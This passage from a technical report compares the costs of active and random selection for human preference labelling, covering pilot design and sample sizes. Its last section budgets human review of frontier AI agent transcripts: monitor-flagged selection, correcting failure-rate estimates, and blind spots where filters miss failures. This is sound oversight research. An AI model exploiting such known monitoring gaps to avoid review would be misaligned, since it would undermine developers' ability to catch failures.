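Generating candidates can cost more with active selection than with random selection. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer every prompt, whereas random selection needs only two responses per prompt. They say their gains are mainly in annotation and that generating responses remains expensive. A pool of ten models, the five largest and five smallest, stayed competitive with the full pool and would cut the number of responses by two thirds. Using only the 15 largest models hurt performance substantially, so variety mattered more than pool size.

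Engineers' time matters most for small projects. Suppose building the selection software takes 80 hours at $75 an hour, or $6,000. For a project whose random labels would cost $250,000, f is 0.024, and with k, m and s at 1.3, 1.25 and 2, the cost ratio is 0.84. If the random labels would cost only $25,000, f is 0.24 and the ratio is 1.05, so the same rule with the same annotators loses money.

### Counting noise only once

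Disagreement is easy to count twice. If the simulated judge gave mixed labels on close pairs, as in the experiment by Asghari's team, s already includes the labels lost to that noise. If the project also takes one vote per pair, m is 1, and with k = 1.3, s = 2 and f = 0.05 the cost ratio is 0.70. Raising m to 1.25 to allow for disagreement would give a ratio of 0.86, reducing the estimated saving from 30% to 14%.

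If the project buys extra votes on chosen pairs, their cost belongs in m. But those votes also make the labels cleaner than the simulated ones, so s should be higher than the published value.

A judge that never contradicts itself, like the one Melikidze's team used, can lead to the opposite mistake. An s measured with such a judge doesn't account for disagreement, so a budget for human annotators needs a higher m or a lower s.

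### Setting up the pilot

A pilot replaces borrowed values with a project's own. According to Margatina and Aletras, a true comparison of selection methods would repeat the whole loop of training, selection and human annotation for each method, which they consider too expensive for academic research. A project that has settled on one rule only has to compare it with random selection:

1. Draw chosen and random items from the same pool and mix them in one queue, in random order.
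2. Hide which items are which, both from annotators and from anyone who checks their work.
3. Give the same annotators both kinds of item, in the same proportions.
4. Send a share of each kind to a second person, who can't see the first answer.
5. Log the time of every judgement, along with ties and skips.
6. Train one model on the chosen items and another on the random items, with the same starting model and settings.
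7. Compare the two models at equal annotator hours, on test items that come from a random draw and have human labels.

The model that selects items should learn only from the labels on the items it selects. If it also learned from labels on the randomly selected items, the pilot would test a mixture of active and random selection.

Skipped items take time but produce no label, so the total should include that time. *Anytime Active Learning* (Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, 2014) studied a case where skips are a particular risk, because annotators had to judge a document after reading only its opening words. Rejected judgements also cost money. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. At that rate, a project pays for 1.18 judgements for every one it keeps. If judgements on actively selected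 items are rejected more often, m rises even without tie-breaks.

Comparing models trained on equal hours of annotation tests s, k and m together. With k = 1.3 and one vote per item, 500 chosen items take as long to label as 650 random ones, so the fair comparison is between a model trained on the first 500 chosen items and one trained on all 650 random items. If the model trained on chosen items is better, selection is worthwhile as long as f is small enough.

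Counting labels rather than annotation time can hide a method's main benefit. In simulations based on user studies, Ramirez-Loaiza's team found that, with one hour of annotation, labelling documents from their first 25 words led to 17% less classification error than labelling them from their first 100. Each label was based on less text, but annotators could label more documents in the hour.

Counting labels can also exaggerate a benefit. The highlighting procedure that CH-Wang and colleagues tested takes only slightly longer than a plain choice but produces an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Most of these pairs are synthetic, made from the passages that annotators disliked, so getting nine times as many pairs per hour doesn't necessarily mean the model learns nine times as much.

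Test items have to be drawn at random because the selection rule would pick the kinds of pairs that one of the models was trained on. Having humans label these items guards against favoring a model that has only learned to match a simulated judge's preferences.

### How many items a pilot needs

The sample sizes here give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). Annotation times have a long tail, so it is easier to compare their logarithms. If σ is the standard deviation of log time, the number of items needed in each group to detect a 15% difference is:

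n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 1.15)²

With σ at 0.8, n is about 515. Times from *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), in which 21 people each judged 100 items from each of two datasets, suggest that 0.8 is cautious for short comparisons. With idle time removed, the mean was 56.2 seconds and the median 48.0 on one dataset, and 57.4 and 47.0 on the other. If the times are log-normal, these means and medians imply a σ of about 0.6, which lowers n to about 290. Comparing each annotator only with themselves reduces n further, because it removes differences in speed between people.

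A test on the logarithms of the times shows whether typical times differ, but k still has to be calculated from the average times. If the median stayed the same while σ rose from 0.8 to 0.9 on chosen items, the average time would rise by 9%, and the test would probably not detect the increase.

Detecting a rise in disagreement from 25% to 32% takes about 650 items per group, and each of them needs two votes. Larger effects need far fewer items:

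| Slowdown (σ = 0.8) | Items per group | Rise in disagreement | Double-labelled items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 515 | 25% to 32% | 650 |
| 30% | 145 | 25% to 35% | 330 |
| 50% | 60 | 25% to 40% | 150 |

Under a policy of two votes plus a tie-break, a seven-point rise in disagreement increases the number of votes by only 3%. But if disagreements come from independent errors, each annotator's error rate rises from about 15% to 20%, and each label carries about 30% less information. That could reduce a saving factor of 2 to about 1.4.

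Collecting two votes on each of 650 items per group takes 2,600 judgements. That is 43 hours at one minute each, or 217 hours at five minutes each, which is about a quarter of the time 10,000 single-vote labels would take at that pace. Double-labelling only a fifth of the items takes fewer judgements, but it leaves 130 double-labelled items per group, enough to detect a rise from 25% to about 41% but not one much smaller. Most of the money isn't lost, since the labels can still go into the final training data. A small project may do better to run a short pilot that could reveal only a large slowdown, or to stay with random selection.

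Comparing the trained models requires its own sample. If people compare the two models' responses directly, it takes about 780 comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. Training also varies from run to run. When Melikidze's team repeated its DRTS rule with five random seeds, the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.025. With that much variation and five runs per group, a gap of less than about 0.04 could be chance. Repeating the training reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion and takes computing time but no annotator time.

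### How pilots go wrong

Annotators may sit idle while a model retrains, in which case paid hours will exceed the sum of the logged times. In a mixed queue, annotators can label random items while they wait, but this hides a cost that would return once most items are chosen. The team should therefore also record how long the queue has no chosen items.

A mixed queue can also hide fatigue, because it breaks up runs of hard items. Ending the pilot with a few sessions of only chosen items would show whether times drift or agreement falls late in a sitting. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* plots annotators' times in the order they worked. The fastest annotator kept a steady pace throughout, which the researchers took as a sign that this person was quick rather than careless.

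If a pilot runs all the random items first, as the live test with two nurses did, labeling times that keep falling from week to week suggest that practice has biased k.

Paying per item keeps k out of the invoices. If the piece rate works out at $15 an hour on random items, then at k = 1.3 annotators earn $11.54 an hour on chosen items, while the bill per judgement stays the same. With s = 2, m = 1.25 and f = 0.05, the cost ratio calculated from the invoices would be 0.68 instead of 0.86. Annotators absorb the difference through lower hourly pay until they rush or leave. Fixed pay can already hide large differences in time. In the crowd study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, pay averaged $12.23 an hour, with a standard deviation of $9.53. The problem shows up in logged times and in hourly earnings that fall as the share of chosen items rises.

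A training failure can make the pilot's results look good. Margatina and Aletras point out that when a model fails to converge, its uncertainty estimates are meaningless, so the selection rule in effect picks at random. The chosen items then match random ones in length, time and agreement, and k and m come out near 1. Checking that the selecting model predicts held-out labels better than chance would catch this failure.

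Trying several rules and reporting the winner can also produce false savings. If five useless rules each have a 5% chance of looking better than random selection by luck, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A team can prevent this by writing down, before labelling starts, its rule, its cut-off for outlying times and the result it needs. If it tries several rules, it should test the winner again on new items.

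### Data that suits only one model

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested how much the benefit of active learning depends on choosing the right selection rule in advance, and what happens when a different model later trains on the chosen data. They replayed four text classification datasets with three types of model and three selection rules. At least one rule beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But a real project has to commit to a single rule, and individual rules beat random selection in only 60.9% of cases.

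When one model chose the data and another learned from it, the share fell to 37.5%. Active selection sometimes did much worse than random selection. On a set of customer reviews, one type of neural network (a CNN) reached 74.1% accuracy with random data, but only 65.2% with data chosen by a committee of another type (LSTMs). For marking names in text, active selection consistently beat random selection, even when a different model learned from the data.

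These were small models by current standards, and none of the tasks involved preferences, but Melikidze and colleagues found a related problem in preference data. Their DeltaQwen rule always pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model and treats the large model's as better. Language models trained on these pairs with DPO gained 0.137 on the four benchmarks, more than with any other rule. Reward models trained on the same pairs gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Anyone who tested only DPO in a pilot would have approved data that was poor for training a reward model.

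A team can check for this problem by training a second type of model on both pilot sets, which requires no new labels. If the actively selected set no longer has an advantage, s applies only while the project keeps its current model and training method.

Lowell and colleagues also object to pilots themselves. Checking a rule requires a fairly large random sample, which is the expense that active selection was supposed to avoid, and early results may not predict later ones. In one of their replays, which trained an LSTM to sort questions by type, active selection was behind random selection at about 480 labels, with 63.8% accuracy against 65.2%. A team that ended its pilot there would have rejected the rule, but at about 950 labels active selection was ahead, with 73.3% against 71.5%.

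This objection applies mostly to s. The project can measure the time and disagreement on an item as soon as people label it, so even a short pilot can show that k and m are too high for any plausible s. Both ratios can still drift, for example if an entropy rule runs out of informative pairs and starts selecting near-ties. Choosing one item in ten at random after the pilot would let the project track them and build up a random dataset for testing later models.

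### What practitioners report

The 2025 survey by Romberg and colleagues had much more favourable results than Lowell's experiments. It covers 33 annotation projects since 2020 in which people labelled items that an algorithm had chosen. Respondents called 30 of the projects successful and said active learning had been effective in 22. In 28 cases, they said they would use it again.

These are impressions rather than measured savings. The survey didn't ask for a comparison with random selection. Of the 48 respondents who had run such a project, only 22 could say how many hours annotation took. The organisers had also emailed 601 people who had published on active learning, and 33 of the 144 respondents came through personal invitations. The most common task was sorting texts into categories, so the answers may not apply to preference labels.

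In the 33 recent projects, eight respondents said a lack of suitable tools had made active learning less effective, and seven cited the work of setting it up. Five mentioned the dependence between dataset and model that Lowell's team measured. Three, all in industry or government, said active learning hadn't reduced annotation costs at all. Among 57 people who had used other methods instead, 14 doubted active learning would cut costs, and 12 had avoided it because they couldn't estimate the saving in advance.

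In 14 of the 29 recent projects with a known waiting time, the average wait between rounds was an hour or more. About half of all active learning users said they would accept waits of ten hours or longer. Waiting costs little if annotators have other work, but paying each one to wait ten hours would cost as much as 120 five-minute comparisons.

In 21 of the 48 projects, hard examples also forced the team to change its annotation scheme partway through, and 12 of those teams then relabelled their earlier examples. Published label savings rarely account for this added cost.

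## Setting a budget for human oversight of frontier models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, run far more AI agents than their staff can watch. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) a week, and people review about 50 of them. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions go to review.

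Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours a week, the full working time of 1,250 people. Some selection is unavoidable, and the right amount depends on what the review is for.

### Training, finding and estimating

Some human review produces labels for training a reward model or an automated judge. For this use, the total-cost formula shows whether active selection is worthwhile. The selected items can be unrepresentative as long as the test items are a random sample.

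Other reviewers look for rare failures so that developers can fix them. The aim is to find as many failures per hour as possible, and selecting which transcripts they read can help a lot. If 1 in 100 random transcripts contains a failure, and 1 in 20 of those picked by a rule does, reviewers using the rule find five times as many failures per transcript. But the rule picks out only the kinds of failure it can detect.

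A team can also use human review to estimate how often failures occur, for instance when deciding whether to release a model. If it selects suspicious transcripts and doesn't correct for that selection, failures will look more common than they are. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction between estimation, where the team wants to know the human ratings themselves, and active learning, where it uses them to improve a model.

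One batch of reviews can serve all three purposes if the team records the probability that the selection rule would pick each transcript.

### Correcting for selection

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a failure. A monitor flags 1,000 of them, including half of the failures. Reviewers read a random half of the flagged transcripts and a random 2% of the rest:

| | Transcripts | Failures | Chance of review | Reviewed | Failures found |
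|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 500 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 50 | 2% | 180 | 1 |

The reviewers find 26 failures in 680 transcripts, an apparent failure rate of 3.8%. The correction weights each failure by 1 divided by its chance of review, so a flagged failure counts as 1/0.5 = 2 and an unflagged one as 1/0.02 = 50. With 25 flagged failures and 1 unflagged, the estimate is 25 × 2 + 1 × 50 = 100 failures in 10,000 transcripts, which matches the true rate of 1%.

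The correction removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate precise. If the reviewers had happened to find no unflagged failures, the estimate would have been 0.5%, and with two it would have been 1.5%. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. With 680 purely random reviews, it would be 0.37 points, but the reviewers would find only about seven failures. Heavy selection therefore finds more failures here but gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate.

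Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how heavily to select when the goal is an estimate. Their method also uses a cheap AI rating of every transcript. If G is the AI's rating, H the person's and π the chance of human review, each transcript contributes:

G + (H − G) / π if a person reviewed it, and G if nobody did

Suppose the AI puts the chance that a transcript contains a failure at 0.2, a person would find one (H = 1), and the chance of review is 0.25. The transcript contributes 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4 if someone reviews it and 0.2 otherwise. Its average contribution is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the person's verdict, so the AI's error cancels out on average.

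The best probability of reviewing an item is proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it, capped at 100%. In the example, the failure rate is nine times as high among flagged transcripts as among the others, so the team should review flagged transcripts at about three times the rate, not 25 times. With 680 reviews, that would lower the standard error to 0.33 points, only slightly below what random selection would give. Angelopoulos and colleagues find that active selection helps most when some items are much harder for the AI than others. If the AI is equally likely to be wrong on every item, the rule is the same as random selection.

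The derivation of the review rate assumes that every human label costs the same. If costs vary, the rate should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of expected error to cost. Flagged transcripts that take one and a half times as long to review would then warrant review at about 2.4 times the rate of the others.

If the team reviews at random instead, the best rate depends on the AI's average squared error E, the variance V of people's verdicts, and the two prices:

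rate = √((AI price / human price) × E / (V − E))

If an AI review costs $0.10 and a human review costs $10, people should check 5% of items when E is a fifth of V and 10% when E is half of V. AI reviews help less when failures are rare. If 1% of transcripts fail, V is 0.0099. An AI judge that misses half of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the sound transcripts has an E of 0.0149, which is larger than V, so by this formula its raw verdicts don't help estimate the failure rate. Turning those verdicts into accurate probabilities would bring E below V, but only by about 16%.

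No correction works for transcripts that the rule has no chance of picking. Very small chances also cause problems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), on sampling rare outputs from language models, warns that if selection seldom reaches some failures, their weights can become so large that the estimate collapses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests where a model is likely to fail, but mixes in random sampling to keep the weights bounded. Drawing 150 reviews at random from all 10,000 transcripts gives every transcript at least a 1.5% chance of review, so no failure counts as more than 67 failures.

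### Two hundred hours of review

A budget in hours shows the tradeoff in reviewing a share of transcripts at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer needs 20 minutes for a random transcript and 30 for a chosen one, and that failures occur in 1% of random transcripts and 5% of chosen ones.

| Plan for 200 hours | Random reviews | Chosen reviews | Failures found | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
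| All random | 600 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| All chosen | 0 | 400 | 20 | 10 |
| A quarter of the hours random | 150 | 300 | about 16 | 12 |

Hours per failure is the same kind of measure as seconds per dissonant tweet in the study by Varadarajan and colleagues. By that measure, choosing all the transcripts is more than three times as efficient as choosing none, even though each chosen transcript takes 50% longer.

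If reviewers spend a quarter of their hours on random transcripts, they find about four fewer failures but get an unbiased sample of 150. Even if that sample contained no failures, the true rate could still be about 2%, since a 2% rate would produce such a sample 5% of the time. At the assumed rate of 1%, this would happen 22% of the time. A sample of 600 with no failures would lower the upper limit on the true rate to 0.5%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours. A team that repeats the exercise every month can pool its random samples, provided the agents and their tasks haven't changed much.

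These counts assume that reviewers are always right. When failures are rare, even occasional false alarms distort the estimated failure rate. If reviewers wrongly report a failure in 1% of sound transcripts, 600 random reviews produce six real failures and six false ones, which doubles the estimate. Reading every reported failure a second time would remedy this with little extra work, because there are so few of them.

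Checking for missed failures requires a different method. Rereading 40 random transcripts that passed would usually turn up nothing, because hardly any passing transcripts contain a failure. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws among the real work and counting how many go undetected. US airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray feeds.

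### When AI takes the easy items

AI judges are so cheap that most teams will want to use them for part of the labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a label cost $0.083 from a crowd worker paid £9 an hour and $0.001 from GPT-5.2.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how to divide preference labeling between people and a language model. They used MultiPref, a dataset whose pairs have both human and AI labels, and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. The mixture predicted to perform best produced a better reward model than either human or AI labels alone. The pairs that benefited from human labels included those with a moderate safety concern or a moderately complex request, so the hardest pairs are not necessarily the best ones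 to give to people.

Still, items that are easy for a model are often easy for people too, so giving them to an AI raises the average cost of the remaining human labels. Suppose a project has 10,000 pairs and pays annotators $30 an hour. 7,000 pairs are easy and take two minutes ($1) each, while 3,000 are hard and take six minutes ($3) each. Labelling everything by hand costs $16,000, or $1.60 per pair. If an AI judge takes the easy pairs, people label 70% fewer pairs, but their bill falls only 44%, to $9,000, because each human label now costs $3. A manager who budgeted for 3,000 labels at the old average of $1.60 would set aside $4,800 and run out of money after 1,600 labels. The time ratio k applies here too, with the AI judge as the selection rule.

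Newer methods divide the work more finely. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send items from a reward model to a stronger AI judge when the reward model is uncertain. If a project adds this step before human review, people will have fewer items to review, and those items will probably be harder. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) routes each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert according to its uncertainty. On common benchmarks, this cut annotation costs by 78.51% while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. That figure covers the whole labelling bill, so a project that already uses an AI judge for its easy items has already made part of the saving.

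Some hard items aren't worth a human label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on reasoning problems, using the model's own majority answer as the label where it seemed reliable. Of the remaining problems, they used correct answers for those where a wrong label would distort training most, and dropped the others. Using correct answers for 20% of the problems brought results much closer to those from training with all the correct answers. The answers came from existing datasets, so the study doesn't show what people would have charged to label the hard problems.

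Experts can also improve the labels that AI produces. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that a small amount of expert input helped language models revise a codebook, the written instructions for labelling, until it outperformed one that experts developed by hand. It suggests asking experts for feedback on difficult cases rather than having them edit the instructions directly. An hour of this feedback affects every item the AI labels afterwards.

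*ACT as Human* (2025) bases the share of items people should check on the AI annotator's measured error rate. If the AI is wrong on 15% of items, people should check at least 15%, plus a buffer, because nobody can pick out exactly the wrong ones. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in the trained model's performance on four of six datasets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calculated that expensive reference labels on about 17% of its items would have given the most precise estimates for the money. The 5% it actually used was enough to rank systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost. A team that only needs to know which of two models is safer can therefore buy fewer expensive labels than one that must report a failure rate.

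### What expert judgement costs

The hourly price of annotators varies by a larger factor than any saving in labels. Crowd workers in the TikTok study earned about $12 an hour, and the experts Hwang and colleagues hired to judge research reports earned $31. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists. At those rates, two hundred hours would cost about $2,400, $6,200 or up to $100,000.

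Usable labels can cost much more than collected ones because some answers have to be discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers paid everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33 instead of $40.98. Carefully recruited local students cost less, at $68.75.

The estimate of 20 minutes per transcript may be too low, since each comparison in OpenAI's GDPval study took professionals over an hour. At an hour each, 200 hours would cover only 200 random transcripts, with two expected failures.

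Using experts doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers assess research proposals written by a language model. They turned the scores into a test of 92 pairs and estimate that other researchers would match the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, so AI judges can't yet replace researchers for this work.

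The 77% agreement applies only to heavily filtered pairs. The researcher who supplied the label had to be strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague, and had to score them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. When researchers first judged the proposals alone, agreement was 53%, barely above chance. A budget for judging unfiltered proposals should start from 53%.

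Four researchers assessed each proposal, each spending 90 minutes alone and another 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals. The 135 proposals took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly one hour per pair in the final test. At an assumed $100 an hour, each pair cost nearly $100. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* still objected that ten minutes per proposal is too little for a considered opinion.

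Discussion took 40% of the hours, and whether it was worthwhile depends on how a project uses the results. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the gain came from discussion rather than from having a second score. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion may have helped researchers judge when to be confident more than it helped them agree.

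Baig and colleagues also analysed why the partners disagreed. In 32% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A second opinion can fix most of those. In another 44%, they had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Extra votes in these cases would mostly measure how divided researchers are.

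### How far to select

The argument for heavy selection is strongest when labeling most items wouldn't help answer the question. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used experts to decide which of two AI judges was closer to human taste. It showed them ten tasks from a pool of 131, choosing only tasks on which the judges disagreed, because a task on which they agree can't show which is better. With random selection, the experts would have spent much of their time on ties. Selection is similarly useful for finding rare failures. At Anthropic's volumes, a purely random sample of 50 transcripts a week would almost never contain one.

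A team that reads only what its filter selects can't estimate how many genuine cases the filter misses. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of one type of fault in the software that runs AI models, filtered a large set of bug reports and kept 780, of which people confirmed 264 as genuine. The researchers then had people read 600 of the excluded reports. Four were genuine, which implies that the filter missed about 45 cases and kept about 85% of the genuine cases. With only four found, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 12 to 115 if the 600 were a simple random sample.

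Frontier companies have missed failures too. A 2026 letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, says that, by the company's account, nobody noticed an April 2026 incident for about three months. The company began reviewing its evaluation records only on July 23, two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure. This supports reading some transcripts that no monitor has flagged. It doesn't show that a small random sample would have been enough, because 150 random transcripts have almost no chance of including a one-in-a-million event. The random share measures common failures and gives some warning of gaps in the filter, but finding very rare failures still depends on better selection rules.

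For most teams, a sensible starting point is to spend most of the hours on chosen transcripts, spend some on random ones, and reserve some for checking. Of the 200 hours, 135 could go to chosen transcripts, 45 to random ones and 20 to second opinions. The first readings would cover 270 chosen and 135 random transcripts and find about 15 failures, one or two fewer than with no reserve. Rereading those 15 would take about seven and a half hours. The rest of the reserve would cover second readings of 37 random transcripts, or the planted flaws that test the reviewers. If the results are meant to train a model, less of the reserve should go to repeat votes, since labels on new items usually improve it more.

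The plan should be in hours because the number of labels is its least certain part. A pilot that spends 10 hours on randomly selected transcripts and 30 hours on chosen ones would cover about 30 random transcripts and 60 chosen ones, enough to replace a badly wrong guess about reading times. It would estimate the failure rate much less precisely. Three failures among the 60 chosen transcripts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%, so the team should keep updating its estimate as reviews come in.

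Selection finds more failures per hour than random review only while the failure rate among chosen transcripts is more than k times the rate among random ones. With the assumed times, k is 1.5, so the chosen transcripts need a failure rate above 1.5%. If they turn out to take 45 minutes each and fail 2% of the time, an hour spent reviewing them finds 0.027 failures on average, compared with 0.03 for random review. In that case, the team should move hours to random review until it has a better selection rule.
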